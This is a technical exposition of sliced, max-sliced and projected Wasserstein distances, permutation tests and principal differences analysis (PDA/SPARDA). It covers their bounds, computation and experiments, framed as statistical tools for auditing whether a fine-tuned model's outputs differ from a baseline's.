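One random line is enough to tell apart any given pair of distributions because it only has to work for that pair, which is fixed before the line is drawn. A fixed list of lines has to work for every pair in a family, which takes hundreds of thousands of lines even if the family contains only Gaussians. If the family is unrestricted, no finite list works, because for any finite set of lines there is a non-Gaussian distribution with the same projections as a Gaussian on all of them. This is a reason to draw new directions for each audit, particularly if the developer could learn a fixed list.

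### How small the projected difference can be

All these results concern whether the projections are exactly equal. An auditor with samples needs to know how different they are, and the sliced distances measure this. On any pair of distributions,

sliced distance ≤ max-sliced distance ≤ full Wasserstein distance

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. For the second, take an optimal coupling in d dimensions and project it onto a line, which gives a coupling of the projected distributions. Projection never moves two points further apart, so the Wasserstein distance on the line is at most the distance in d dimensions, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains.

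The sliced distance is zero only when P = Q. If it is zero, the projections of P and Q agree in almost every direction. The distance between the projections changes continuously with direction, so they agree in every direction, and P = Q by the Cramér–Wold theorem. The max-sliced distance is at least as large, so it is also zero only when P = Q.

If fine-tuning moves every vector by the same vector v, the full W1 is ‖v‖. The max-sliced W1 is also ‖v‖, because projecting onto the direction of v preserves the full length of the shift. The sliced W1 is much smaller because it averages the projected shift |θ·v| over all directions θ. In d dimensions this average is about √(2/(πd)) times ‖v‖, which is 2.9% of the full W1 when d = 768. *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (2026) gives exact formulas for the full and sliced W1 in this case.

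Even in two dimensions, no fixed factor limits how much smaller the sliced distance can be than the full distance. *Sharp Comparisons Between Sliced and Standard 1-Wasserstein Distances* (Carlier, Figalli and colleagues, 2025) compares a Gaussian spread along the horizontal axis with the same Gaussian after adding a slight vertical spread of standard deviation ε. The full W1 is proportional to ε, and projecting onto the vertical axis preserves all of it. In most other directions the horizontal spread obscures the vertical one, so the sliced W1 is only of order ε² |log ε|. For ε = 0.01, the full distance is 0.0080 and the sliced distance is 0.00014, about 57 times smaller.

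In the other direction, a small projected distance does put a limit on the full distance, but a weak one in high dimensions. For distributions on the unit ball, Bobkov and Götze (2024), in *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance*, prove that

W1(P, Q) ≤ 18 · M^(2/(d+2))

where M is the max-sliced W1. Their proof is a quantitative version of the argument with characteristic functions. If M is small, then |φ_P(ξ) − φ_Q(ξ)| ≤ 2‖ξ‖M, so the two characteristic functions nearly agree when ξ is short. Short ξ correspond to coarse features of the distributions and long ξ to fine detail, about which the bound gives little information. Bobkov and Götze therefore blur both distributions by adding random noise of length at most ε, which changes W1 by at most 2ε. What remains of the distance is at most of order M ε^(−d/2). The two terms balance when ε = M^(2/(d+2)),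 which gives the exponent.

Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026) proved in *Nearly Sharp Comparison Results for Sliced and Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* that no better exponent is possible, which had been an open question. For every d ≥ 2 and every small enough ρ, they construct two distributions on the unit ball whose full W1 is at least ρ and whose max-sliced W1 is at most a constant times ρ^(1+d/2). When d = 8 the power is 5, so up to constants, two distributions with a full distance near 0.1 can have a max-sliced distance of 0.00001, which means that even along the best possible line the difference is about one ten-thousandth of the full distance.

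Niles-Weed and Shkrob build P and Q from thin discs. Both distributions have mass in and around each disc but arrange it differently across the thickness, with the first d + 1 moments matched. Projecting onto a line perpendicular to the disc reveals this difference. If the line is tilted by more than a small angle, the disc's much greater width blurs the difference almost completely. Carlier and colleagues used a single disc to make the averaged distance small, but a search over directions would find the line perpendicular to it. Niles-Weed and Shkrob therefore use many discs facing in different directions, each with an equal share of the mass. In eight dimensions, with a full distance of 0.1, the number of discs is of order 10,000. Nearly all the mass still has to move about 0.1, but any one line is nearly perpendicular to only a handful of discs, so the distance between the projections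 onto that line is only about 0.1/10,000.

For the averaged distance, Carlier and colleagues prove that the best exponent is 1/d, slightly better than the 1/(d + 1) that Nicolas Bonnotte had proved over a decade earlier. In eight dimensions, two distributions can therefore have a full distance of 0.1 and a sliced distance on the order of 0.00000001. Averaging over k-dimensional projections instead of lines improves the exponent to 1/(d − k + 1), but this helps little unless k is close to d. The best exponents for W2 are still unknown, but *Stability of the k-Plane Transform on Measures and Hölder-Type Comparisons* (2026) proves a similar bound for the max-sliced version.

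These are worst cases, and fine-tuning is unlikely to produce thousands of discs with matched moments. It could more plausibly cause a milder version of the problem by slightly altering the answers to many kinds of prompt, each in its own direction. The max-sliced distance would then capture one or a few of these changes and miss most of the total change. If fine-tuning instead moves most outputs in the same direction, as in the simple shift, the distance along the best line is nearly the full distance.

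### Better bounds for discrete distributions

The comparison improves greatly when a model's outputs take only a few distinct values, such as a stock of standard refusals. Niles-Weed and Shkrob consider a distribution Q concentrated on separate points, called atoms, and assume that the cheapest way to turn P into Q moves every point to its nearest atom. Then

W_p(P, Q) ≤ C √d · K · SW_p(P, Q)

for every p ≥ 1, where SW_p is the sliced distance and C is a constant that does not depend on the distributions or the dimension. K measures how crowded the atoms are around the points of P and never exceeds the number of atoms. The full distance is now at most a fixed multiple of the sliced one, with no root. With 20 atoms in 768 dimensions, the multiple is at most about 554C. If the full distance is 0.1, the sliced distance is at least 0.00018/C, which is small but incomparably better than the general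 bound.

The assumption fits a fine-tuned model that paraphrases each stock answer slightly and uses them all as often as before. It fails if the model keeps the same answers and changes only their frequencies, because probability must then move from one atom to another. For that case, Niles-Weed and Shkrob cite an earlier bound by Doss, Wu and colleagues. When both distributions have at most N atoms, the full W1 is at most the max-sliced W1 times a factor that depends only on d and N. But open-ended text has so many possible outputs that neither bound is likely to be very useful. Niles-Weed and Shkrob also prove that the factor K is necessary, apart from logarithmic terms.

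The Cramér–Wold theorem thus guarantees that a revealing direction exists, but it doesn't specify how many samples an auditor needs to find it or to detect the difference along it. In the eight-dimensional worst case, the distance along even the best line is only 0.00001. *Sharp Bounds for Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Boedihardjo, 2024) proves that for bounded vectors the sampling error of the max-sliced distance shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Reducing the error to 0.00001 would therefore take on the order of ten billion outputs from each model.

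## Averaging over random directions: the sliced Wasserstein test

An auditor who doesn't know where a model's outputs have changed can compare them along lines in many directions and average the results. This average is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which Nguyen credits to a 2011 paper by Julien Rabin, Gabriel Peyré, Julie Delon and Marc Bernot. For W2 the definition is

SW2(P, Q)² = E[ W2²(θ·X, θ·Y) ]

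Here X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, W2(θ·X, θ·Y) is the distance between the distributions of the two projections, and E is the average over directions θ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Sliced W1 (SW1) is the plain average of W1 over the same directions.

Nobody can project onto infinitely many lines, so the auditor estimates the average from L random ones:

1. Draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length, which gives a uniformly random direction. Repeat this L times.
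2. Project the n vectors from each model onto each direction.
3. For each direction, sort the two sets of coordinates, match them in order and average the squared gaps.
4. Average the results over the L directions and take the square root.

The running time grows as Ldn for the projections plus Ln log n for the sorting, according to *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues, 2021). With 1,000 outputs per model (n), 1,280 dimensions (d) and 1,280 directions (L), the projections for both models take about 3.3 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in a fraction of a second.

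The number of directions needed for a given absolute error does not grow with the dimension. For W1, Xu and Huang (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the estimated average is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

L ≥ 2(m_P + m_Q)² log(2/δ) / ((d − 1)ε²)

where m_P and m_Q are the average lengths of the vectors. The dimension appears in the denominator because the distance along a line changes only gradually as the line turns, and any such function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional sphere. For vectors of length 1 in 1,280 dimensions, 231 directions keep the error below 0.01 with 95% probability. But in that many dimensions the sliced distance itself may be no larger than 0.01.

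### How averaging dilutes a change

As with W1, averaging shrinks a shift that moves every vector by the same v, of length s. Along a direction θ, W2 is again |θ·v|. By symmetry we can take v to lie along the first axis, and then (θ·v)² = s²θ₁². The squares of the d coordinates of θ sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Therefore

SW2 = s/√d

A shift of 0.5 in 1,280 dimensions gives a sliced W2 of about 0.014. Nadjahi and colleagues prove more generally that, even if the distributions also differ in shape, the squared sliced W2 is the squared distance between the means, divided by d, plus the squared sliced W2 between the distributions after centring both at zero.

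The distance is small because nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to v. In 1,280 dimensions, only about one direction in 3,000 preserves more than a tenth of the shift. Tran, Bai and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* that an estimate from a limited number of directions is often too low for this reason. They also write that the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true for landing close to one particular line by chance, but Xu and Huang's bound shows that it is not true for estimating the average to a fixed error.

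A small distance does not by itself weaken a permutation test, because dividing every distance by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged. Tran and colleagues show that if both distributions lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the sliced distance in the full space is a fixed multiple of the sliced distance within the subspace. Dimensions in which nothing varies therefore don't reduce the test's power, but dimensions in which the outputs vary for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning do.

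Suppose the vectors are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 1,280 dimensions, and fine-tuning shifts the mean by 0.5. An auditor who knew the direction of the shift could project onto it and detect the change with 80% power from about 63 outputs per model. On a single typical random line, the shift is only 0.014 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 80,000 outputs. Averaging over all directions reduces this to about 1,000, because noise fluctuates much less in the average than on any one line. This is about 16 times as many outputs as the auditor would need if the direction were known, but collecting them is often feasible.

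### Most projections look Gaussian

Changes of shape are harder to detect than shifts, because most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian even when the data themselves do not. *Projections of Probability Distributions* (Meckes, 2011) traces this idea to a 1906 monograph by Émile Borel, who proved it for points spread uniformly over a sphere. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman made a major contribution in 1984. Meckes's own theorem applies to centred vectors of roughly equal length, provided that no direction has much more variance than the others.

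One of Meckes's examples shows how much structure random projections can hide. The distribution is uniform over 2d points, which lie at distance √d from the origin in both directions along each coordinate axis. Projecting onto a direction θ sends these points to ±√d θᵢ. For a random direction, the numbers √d θᵢ behave almost like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the histogram of the projected points is close to a bell curve. When d = 1,280, a model with only 2,560 possible outputs would look, on nearly every line, like one whose outputs follow a standard Gaussian in all 1,280 dimensions. The full W2 between these two distributions is about 48, but the sliced W2 is less than 0.1. Along a coordinate axis, where all but two of the points land on zero, W2 is about 1.3.

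Nadjahi and colleagues used this effect to compute the sliced distance without drawing any directions. If every projection is nearly Gaussian, only its mean and variance matter, and averaging over directions gives

SW2(P, Q)² ≈ ( ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + (√V_P − √V_Q)² ) / d

where m_P and m_Q are now the mean vectors and V_P and V_Q are the total variances, summed over all dimensions. They prove that the error of the approximation goes to zero as d grows if the coordinates depend only weakly on one another. They wanted a faster calculation, but the formula has a discouraging implication for auditors. Under these conditions the sliced W2 measures little more than a shift of the mean and a change in overall spread.

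A change in how two properties vary together affects neither quantity. In the earlier example, the correlation between the confidence and accuracy scores went from 0.8 to −0.8. If those two scores are among 1,280 coordinates, and the others are independent with variance 1 in both models, the approximation gives exactly zero. The true value is slightly larger. Along θ the two variances are 1 + 1.6θ₁θ₂ and 1 − 1.6θ₁θ₂, so the standard deviations differ by about 1.6θ₁θ₂, and the root mean square of this difference over all directions is about 1.6/d, or 0.00125. The best line gives 0.89. A mean shift of 0.89 would give a sliced W2 of 0.025, twenty times as much, because averaging divides a shift by √d but a change in correlation by about d.

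Vectors of real text probably don't fully meet the conditions. Images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and Tran and colleagues cite estimates below 50 for two large collections. If text vectors do too, the Gaussian effect is weaker than in these examples. A model that refuses many requests may also produce a separate cluster of refusals, and the variance would then be unusually large along the direction from that cluster to the other answers. A sliced distance would detect a change in the refusal rate more easily than the theory suggests, but it would still be poor at detecting a subtle change in the relation between two properties of ordinary answers.

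### A distance needs a reference

A sliced Wasserstein distance alone does not show whether a model has changed. In the Gaussian example with 1,280 dimensions, two samples of 1,000 outputs from the same model are about 0.08 apart in sliced W2, and a shift of 0.5 raises this by only about 0.001. The test can still detect the shift because distances between samples from the same model vary by only about 0.0005.

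More data reduces this background distance only slowly. Xu and Huang prove that the average sliced W1 between a sample of size n and the distribution it came from shrinks as n^(−1/2) when the tails are not too heavy, and that it shrinks no faster for any distribution unless all its outputs are identical. The background distance also depends on the distribution. Tran and Schreuder simulated pairs of samples from identical distributions in two dimensions, with 8,000 points in each sample and 8,000 directions, and repeated this 4,000 times for a Gaussian, a uniform square and a mixture of two Gaussians. The spread of squared distances differed markedly among the three, so a threshold calibrated on one kind of data would be wrong for another.

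A simple remedy is to divide by a distance measured within one of the two sets. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, do this with a score called WiRED, the Wasserstein ratio of embedded representations. They were studying methods that try to tell which images a model was trained on. The usual benchmarks compare training images with other images, and the two sets can differ for unrelated reasons; in one benchmark, more than a decade separated them. To measure such differences, Zhu and colleagues take two non-overlapping subsets A and B of the first set and an equally large subset C of the second, and compute

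WiRED = SW(A, C) / SW(A, B)

They do this with two encoders, one for image content and one for fine texture, and keep the larger ratio. A value near 1 means the two sets are about as far apart as two parts of the same set. The benchmark image sets scored between 2.10 and 6.60. Seven pairs of sets from standard training and test splits, which should have matched, scored between 0.94 and 1.25.

An auditor could compute the same ratio for two models by splitting the baseline outputs in half. The ratio is easy to read, but it has no p-value, and a single random split makes the denominator noisy. It also depends on the sample size. If the models differ at all, the numerator approaches the true distance as n grows while the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the ratio grows without limit. With smaller samples, a real change can barely raise the ratio. In the Gaussian example, the shift of 0.5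 gives a ratio of only about 1.02 with 1,000 outputs per model, although a permutation test would detect it about four times out of five.

### Tran and Schreuder's permutation test

Tran and Schreuder replace the single split with many random ones. Their method is an ordinary permutation test with the sliced distance as its statistic. It draws L directions once and uses them for the original labelling and all B shuffles.

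The shuffles add little to the running time because shuffling labels doesn't move any points, so the pooled outputs stay in the same order along each direction. The auditor sorts them once per direction, and each shuffle takes a single pass down the sorted list. With N outputs in total, d dimensions, L directions and B shuffles, the test takes time proportional to LN(d + log N + B). For 1,280 dimensions and 199 shuffles, the shuffles take about a sixth as many steps as the projections.

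The false positive rate is at most 5% for any number of directions, even one, because the auditor draws them without using the labels. Using too few directions only reduces power. An earlier test by Xu and Huang sets the threshold by bootstrapping (drawing new samples from the pooled data with replacement), and its false positive rate is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

Power is harder to analyse, because the threshold is itself random and depends on the data. Tran and Schreuder first bound how far the shuffled distances can stray from their average, using the fact that swapping two labels changes the distance only slightly. They then bound the average itself, using a known result about how well a random subset of points on a line matches the whole set. If no vector is longer than D, their theorem guarantees the chosen level of power whenever

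SW_p(P, Q)^p ≥ C / √min(L, n)

where p is 1 for W1 and 2 for W2, and n is the size of the smaller sample. C depends on D, p, the error rates and the number of shuffles, but not on the dimension. The smaller of L and n sets the limit, so the number of directions should grow in proportion to the sample. For W2 the condition applies to the squared distance, which means that the smallest sliced W2 covered by the guarantee shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

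Tran and Schreuder also prove that no test can improve on the rate n^(−1/2), so theirs is minimax optimal, meaning that its worst-case guarantee is the best possible up to a constant. The proof uses only two possible outputs. Suppose the baseline model gives each of two answers half the time, and the fine-tuned model gives the first with probability 1/2 + h. Telling the models apart is then equivalent to detecting a biased coin, which takes on the order of 1/h² tosses. With n outputs, no method can detect a bias h much smaller than n^(−1/2). The sliced W1 between the models is proportional to h, so the same rate applies to it.

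This optimality is limited because it measures the separation between the models by the sliced distance, which averaging makes small when the change is confined to one direction. For a mean shift of size s, the sliced W1 is about 0.8s/√d, so the number of outputs that the theorem requires grows in proportion to d/s², even though C does not depend on d. In the proof that no test can do better, the constant for W1 shrinks as 1/√d while C stays the same, so the test is optimal in how its power depends on n but not necessarily on d.

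The constant is also far too large for planning an audit. For vectors of length at most 1, as many random directions as outputs, 199 shuffles and 80% power, the proof gives C ≈ 19.5 for W1. Detecting a shift of 0.5 in 1,280 dimensions would then require about three million outputs from each model. But a hundred would be ample if the vectors varied about equally in every direction, because their length limit would then keep the standard deviation in each direction to at most about 0.028, and the shift is about 18 times that.

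### Experiments against kernel tests and a searched projection

Simulations give a better idea of power in practice. Tran and Schreuder compared their test with kernel tests, which compare the average similarity of points within and between the two samples, and with a projected Wasserstein test, which searches for the projection that best separates the samples. The projected test had to find a three-dimensional projection on half the data and test it on the other half, because a projection chosen and tested on the same data would seem to separate the samples better than it does. Each test used 200 shuffles, and they estimated power from 150 repetitions, which leaves a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

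In the first experiment, both distributions were Gaussian in 60 dimensions with the same mean. One had standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the other had 2.7 in two coordinates and 1 in the rest. The searched test was the most powerful, since a three-dimensional projection can include both altered coordinates and exclude most of the other 58. Along a random line, the change raises the variance from 1 to only 1.21 on average, but the sliced test was still competitive with kernel tests that used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, two common measures of similarity.

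The second experiment compared points spread uniformly over the surface of a five-dimensional ball with points spread uniformly through its interior. The sliced test clearly beat the searched one, even with few directions. It also beat the Gaussian kernel, though the Laplace kernel did best. Searching fails because the problem is symmetric. The variance along every line is 1/5 for the surface and 1/7 for the interior, so the searched test gives up half its data without finding a better projection.

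A third experiment compared images of handwritten sixes with a mixture of 85% sixes and 15% nines. This resembles an audit more closely than the other two experiments, because fine-tuning may also change a minority of answers substantially and leave the rest alone. The sliced test detected the mixture effectively. But sixes and nines differ in many pixels, so the change is probably visible along many lines. A harmful answer and a harmless one on the same topic may be much closer together in an encoder's space.

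The sliced test did worst when only the mean shifted, in an experiment in Tran and Schreuder's supplement. They moved the mean of a 60-dimensional Gaussian by 0.6 in each of two coordinates, a total distance of 0.85. The sliced test had less power than all three kernel tests, including one with a linear kernel, which compares only the means. The linear test had been the weakest in the first two experiments, where the means were equal, but improved greatly here. The sliced W2 for this shift is 0.11, while the standard deviation along every line is 1.

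With 140 points in each sample, power rose steadily as the number of directions L increased. A small set of random directions covers some parts of the space more heavily than others, which adds noise. For a mean shift in Gaussian data, the spread of the shuffled distances due to differences in the means is proportional to √(1/d + 1/L). Using as many directions as dimensions therefore makes this spread about 41% larger than it would be with infinitely many directions. Using five times as many directions as dimensions makes it about 10% larger, but for a 1,280-dimensional encoder that would mean 6,400 directions.

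Tran and Schreuder conclude that their test performs consistently well without tuning. That is fair for the first three experiments, but the mean shift is a serious exception, since a general change in tone, length or caution could easily move the average vector. An auditor who expects such a change would do better to compare the means directly. The comparison also somewhat favours the sliced test, because the kernel tests used a standard rule of thumb for their settings and Tran and Schreuder left out methods that combine several kernels. They also ran the searched test with its default settings, because they found no practical guidance on choosing them.

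## Searching for the direction of greatest difference

Averaging over random lines dilutes a change that shows along only a few of them. An auditor who could find the line along which the two distributions differ most would measure a far larger distance. That line also gives each coordinate a weight, which is a clue to what has changed.

*Principal Differences Analysis* (Mueller and Jaakkola, 2015) introduces a method, PDA, that searches for the direction along which two samples have the largest squared W2. Mueller and Jaakkola had fields such as biology in mind, where a researcher measures many variables on two populations and wants to know whether the populations differ and which variables account for the difference. An auditor comparing outputs from two models has the same two questions.

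### The matching and the eigenvector

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors from the baseline model, y₁, …, yₙ the vectors from the fine-tuned model, and β a direction. Let J(β) be the squared W2 between the two projected samples. PDA looks for the β that makes J(β) largest. Because β and −β give the same distance, it requires the first coordinate of β to be at least zero.

Sorting is the quick way to compute J(β), but the definition through matchings reveals more of the structure. A matching M is an n × n table of non-negative weights in which every row and every column sums to 1/n, and M_ij is the share of mass that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. The squared W2 is the cost of the cheapest matching:

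J(β) = min over M of Σ M_ij (β·xᵢ − β·yⱼ)²

Now write z_ij = xᵢ − yⱼ. Since (β·z)² = βᵀ(zzᵀ)β, the direction comes out of the sum, and PDA becomes

max over β, min over M, of βᵀ W_M β, where W_M = Σ M_ij z_ij z_ijᵀ

W_M is a d × d matrix that summarises the differences between matched outputs. If the matching were fixed, the best β would be the eigenvector of W_M with the largest eigenvalue. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which one set of points varies most, solves the same problem with a covariance matrix in place of W_M.

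The trouble is that the cheapest matching changes with the direction. Take two outputs from each model, and give each a score for confidence and a score for accuracy. The baseline outputs are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the confident answer is the accurate one. The fine-tuned outputs are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the confident answer is wrong. Start from β = (0.8, 0.6):

1. The projections are −1.4 and 1.4 for the baseline model, and −0.2 and 0.2 for the fine-tuned model.
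2. Matching them in order gives two gaps of 1.2, so J = 1.44 and W2 = 1.2.
3. The matched outputs differ by (0, −2) and (0, 2), so W_M has a 4 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

The top eigenvector of this matrix is (0, 1), the accuracy axis. With the old matching, J would be 4 along it. But both models have accuracy scores of −1 and 1, so after sorting again the true value of J is zero, and solving the eigenvector problem has replaced a good direction with one of the worst.

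A small step along the gradient does better. As long as the matching stays the same, the gradient of J is 2W_Mβ, here (0, 4.8). A step of size 0.05 moves β to (0.8, 0.84), and dividing by the length, 1.16, gives (0.69, 0.72). W2 along this direction is 1.38. The maximum over all directions is √2, about 1.41, at (0.71, 0.71).

### Why the search can get stuck

For a fixed matching, βᵀW_Mβ is a bowl-shaped function of β. J(β) is the minimum of these functions over all matchings, so it can have several peaks. With the four outputs above, J(β) = 4 min(β₁², β₂²), which is zero on both axes and reaches its maximum of 2 on both diagonals. Here the two peaks are equally high, but in general a search that only moves uphill can stop at a lower peak.

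Mueller and Jaakkola give an example with two Gaussians in three dimensions, both with mean zero and variance 1 in every coordinate. In the first Gaussian, coordinate 1 has correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 with coordinates 2 and 3. In the second, coordinates 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.9 and coordinate 3 is independent. The W2 distance between their projections has a peak of about 0.79 near the direction (0.71, 0.70, 0.08) and a lower one of about 0.54 near (0.71, −0.62, −0.34). With 1,000 points from each distribution, gradient ascent from a random start found a much worse direction than their full method did.

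### Relaxation, then ascent

The first of the full method's two stages, RELAX, replaces the problem with an easier one that has no false peaks. If B = ββᵀ, a d × d matrix, then βᵀW_Mβ equals tr(W_M B), the sum of the diagonal entries of W_M B, which is linear in B. The minimum of many linear functions is concave, so it has no false peaks over a convex set. The matrices ββᵀ do not form a convex set, because the average of two of them usually has rank two. RELAX therefore drops the rank-one requirement and allows every positive semidefinite B whose diagonal sums to 1.

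Such a B is a weighted mixture of several directions, and tr(W_M B) is the weighted average of the squared gaps along them, all computed with the same matching. Since the enlarged set still contains every ββᵀ, the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the true one. If the best B has rank one, the relaxation is tight and B gives the best direction exactly. Otherwise, RELAX returns the top eigenvector of B as an approximation.

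RELAX works with the dual of the transport problem, which assigns one number to each output, so it doesn't have to store an n × n matching. It alternates small steps in these numbers and in B, and after each step it moves B back into the allowed set by adjusting its eigenvalues. Every iteration goes through all n² pairs of outputs. Mueller and Jaakkola estimate d³n² operations per iteration, although the steps they list seem to need only about d²n² + d³. For 1,000 outputs per model in 768 dimensions, even the lower figure is about 600 billion operations per iteration. When the samples are large, Mueller and Jaakkola suggest using random pairs instead of all of them.

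The second stage, called tightening, runs gradient ascent on J from the direction that RELAX found. Each step projects the outputs, sorts them and moves β as in the worked example. A step takes on the order of dn log n operations, fewer than ten million for the same outputs. The order of the outputs along the line barely changes between small steps, so a sorting method that is fast on nearly sorted lists saves more time.

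The second stage matters even when the relaxation gives the correct maximum. For the four outputs, the relaxed and true maxima are both 2. Both diagonal directions reach this value, but so does the average of their matrices, which is half the identity matrix. Every direction is a top eigenvector of that matrix, including the axes, where the distance is zero. The gradient is also zero on the axes, so ascent would have to start slightly off them.

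Mueller and Jaakkola describe three large-sample situations in which the relaxation is nearly tight:

- Some line preserves nearly all of the full Wasserstein distance, as when the means are far apart and both samples have little spread. The relaxed maximum always lies between the squared max-sliced W2 and the squared full W2, so it has little room to exceed the true value.
- Both distributions are Gaussian with different means and nearly equal covariances. The best direction is then the line through the two means.
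- Both are Gaussian with the same mean, and one direction dominates the difference between their covariances, for example because the variance of some features has changed.

The argument for the third case is weaker than for the others because it relies on a formula for W2 between Gaussians that is correct only when the two covariance matrices have the same principal axes. None of the three cases covers several unrelated changes of similar size, which fine-tuning could well produce. Mueller and Jaakkola also prove bounds on what PDA can detect, but the bounds apply to the true maximum, which they warn the algorithms may miss on badly behaved problems.

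### A sparse direction

In 768 dimensions, the best direction generally has 768 nonzero weights, which are hard to interpret. Sparse differences analysis (SPARDA) is a version of PDA that allows at most k nonzero weights, so the distance depends only on those k features. If three of fifty behaviour scores have nonzero weights, the auditor knows which three to examine and can read the outputs that score highest on their weighted combination.

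Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes the optimisation even harder, so RELAX instead subtracts a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of B's entries. After each step, it shrinks every entry towards zero by a small amount and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. The second stage sets all but the largest weights to zero after every gradient step, keeping as many as RELAX left nonzero. Mueller and Jaakkola choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one whose direction gives the largest distance on held-out samples.

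Behaviour scores have names, but a single coordinate of a text encoder usually has no clear meaning, so a sparse direction in the encoder's space may be no easier to interpret than a dense one. The weights also depend on the units of the scores. A score that runs from 0 to 100 will dominate one that runs from 0 to 1, because squared W2 uses raw differences without adjusting for each score's range. An auditor should therefore put the scores on comparable scales before the search.

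### Methods that look for one kind of difference

Statisticians had long projected two samples onto a single line, but most of their methods choose the line for a particular kind of difference. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) chooses the line that maximises the difference in means relative to the spread within each sample. A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the flat boundary with the widest margin between the two samples. Neither method works on the four outputs in the worked example. Both models' outputs have mean (0, 0), so there is no difference in means for LDA to maximise, and no straight line puts the baseline outputs on one side and the fine-tuned outputs on the other. PDA finds a diagonal along which the baseline outputs lie far apart and the fine-tuned outputs coincide.

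DiProPerm (direction-projection-permutation) is closer to PDA. It trains a linear classifier such as an SVM, projects both samples onto the line perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and applies a one-dimensional test with shuffled labels. Because the classifier does not choose the direction that maximises the test statistic, DiProPerm can separate the samples reasonably well and still miss a larger difference in shape along another direction.

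LDA, a more specialised method, can be solved exactly with a single matrix calculation, and it should need fewer samples than PDA when the change is a shift of the mean. PDA suits an auditor who does not know what kind of change to expect.

### What Mueller and Jaakkola found

Their first comparison used MADELON, an artificial dataset from a 2003 feature selection competition. It has 500 features and two classes of 1,000 points each. Five features place the points at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and the classes differ only in how these features combine. Another 15 are noisy combinations of the first five, and the other 480 are useless. The task is to pick out the 20 relevant features.

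At many settings of λ, SPARDA selected 14 relevant features and no useless ones. When cross-validation chose λ, SPARDA selected 17 relevant features and 29 useless ones, so most of that list would mislead an auditor. The competing methods found fewer of the relevant features. Logistic regression with a sparsity penalty picked out five efficiently but did poorly at finding the rest, and the SVM that won the competition used only eight. This is partly because a classifier doesn't need features that duplicate information from others. SPARDA's longer list is more useful for an audit because it describes the change more fully.

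The second experiment measured how well each method detects a change as the number of irrelevant features grows. Mueller and Jaakkola drew 100 points from each of two Gaussian distributions with mean zero. The features came in blocks of three, and only the first block had different covariances in the two distributions. They added blocks with matching covariances until there were 60 features, repeated the experiment ten times, and averaged the p-values from permutation tests with 100 shuffles. For each shuffle, they reran SPARDA's whole search, including the choice of λ.

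SPARDA gave clearly the lowest p-values as the number of features grew, followed by ordinary PDA and then DiProPerm. With only the three relevant features present, SPARDA matched the full Wasserstein distance and a kernel test, which both use the whole space. The experiment suits SPARDA because the change affects only three features and does not alter the means. It also had only ten repetitions, and 60 features are far fewer than a text encoder has coordinates. The gap between SPARDA and PDA suggests that an unrestricted search loses power even at this size.

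The third study used real data on the activity of 10,305 genes in 1,691 cells from the somatosensory cortex and 1,314 cells from the hippocampus of young mice. Nobody knows the full list of genes whose activity differs between the two regions, so Mueller and Jaakkola compared SPARDA's ranking with published biology and with LIMMA, a standard method that tests each gene for a difference in its mean. Many of the genes SPARDA ranked highest were known to have roles in these parts of the brain.

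A comparison of means can overlook differences like the one in the gene *Snca*, which is linked to Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. SPARDA ranked it 11th, while LIMMA ranked it 349th by p-value, and it came 95th by the size of its mean difference. Between the two regions, a large share of cells moves from low to high activity, but the whole distribution does not simply shift. Fine-tuning could similarly make a model answer a minority of requests very differently and the rest as before.

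The direction was less sparse than it appears from a table of top genes. The largest weight listed is 0.0593, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. If no gene has a larger weight in absolute value, at least 285 genes must have nonzero weights. A list that long is more useful for ranking genes than for explaining the difference.

Mueller and Jaakkola then took the 500 most active genes and rescaled each to have mean zero and variance 1 within each region. This removes differences in the average and spread of single genes, so the remaining differences come mostly from how the genes vary together. The search now gave more weight to a different set of genes, many with known roles in signalling and regulation. An auditor can rescale behaviour scores in the same way to remove larger, less interesting changes while preserving a reversed correlation between two scores.

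### The max-sliced Wasserstein distance

Four years later, *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu and colleagues, 2019) defined the max-sliced W2 as the largest W2 along any direction, which is the square root of what PDA maximises. The paper does not cite Mueller and Jaakkola, and it had a different purpose, which was to train generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces images and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. The paper used the max-sliced distance because random directions gave the generator too weak a training signal.

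Deshpande and colleagues trained the discriminator as a classifier and used the weights of its last layer as the direction, rather than solving the maximisation directly. For the simplest such substitute, the direction between the two sample means, they prove that the squared W2 is at least the squared distance between the means and at most the true maximum. When the means coincide, as in the worked example, this lower bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The problem is less serious in a GAN, because the discriminator also learns the features and can turn a difference in shape into a difference in means.

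Deshpande and colleagues judged that a generator trained with one direction produced images of faces and bedrooms as good as or better than those from a sliced version with 10,000 random directions. They support this with sample images, so the comparison is informal, but it suggests that a good direction can replace thousands of random ones and that a classifier can find it with little computation.

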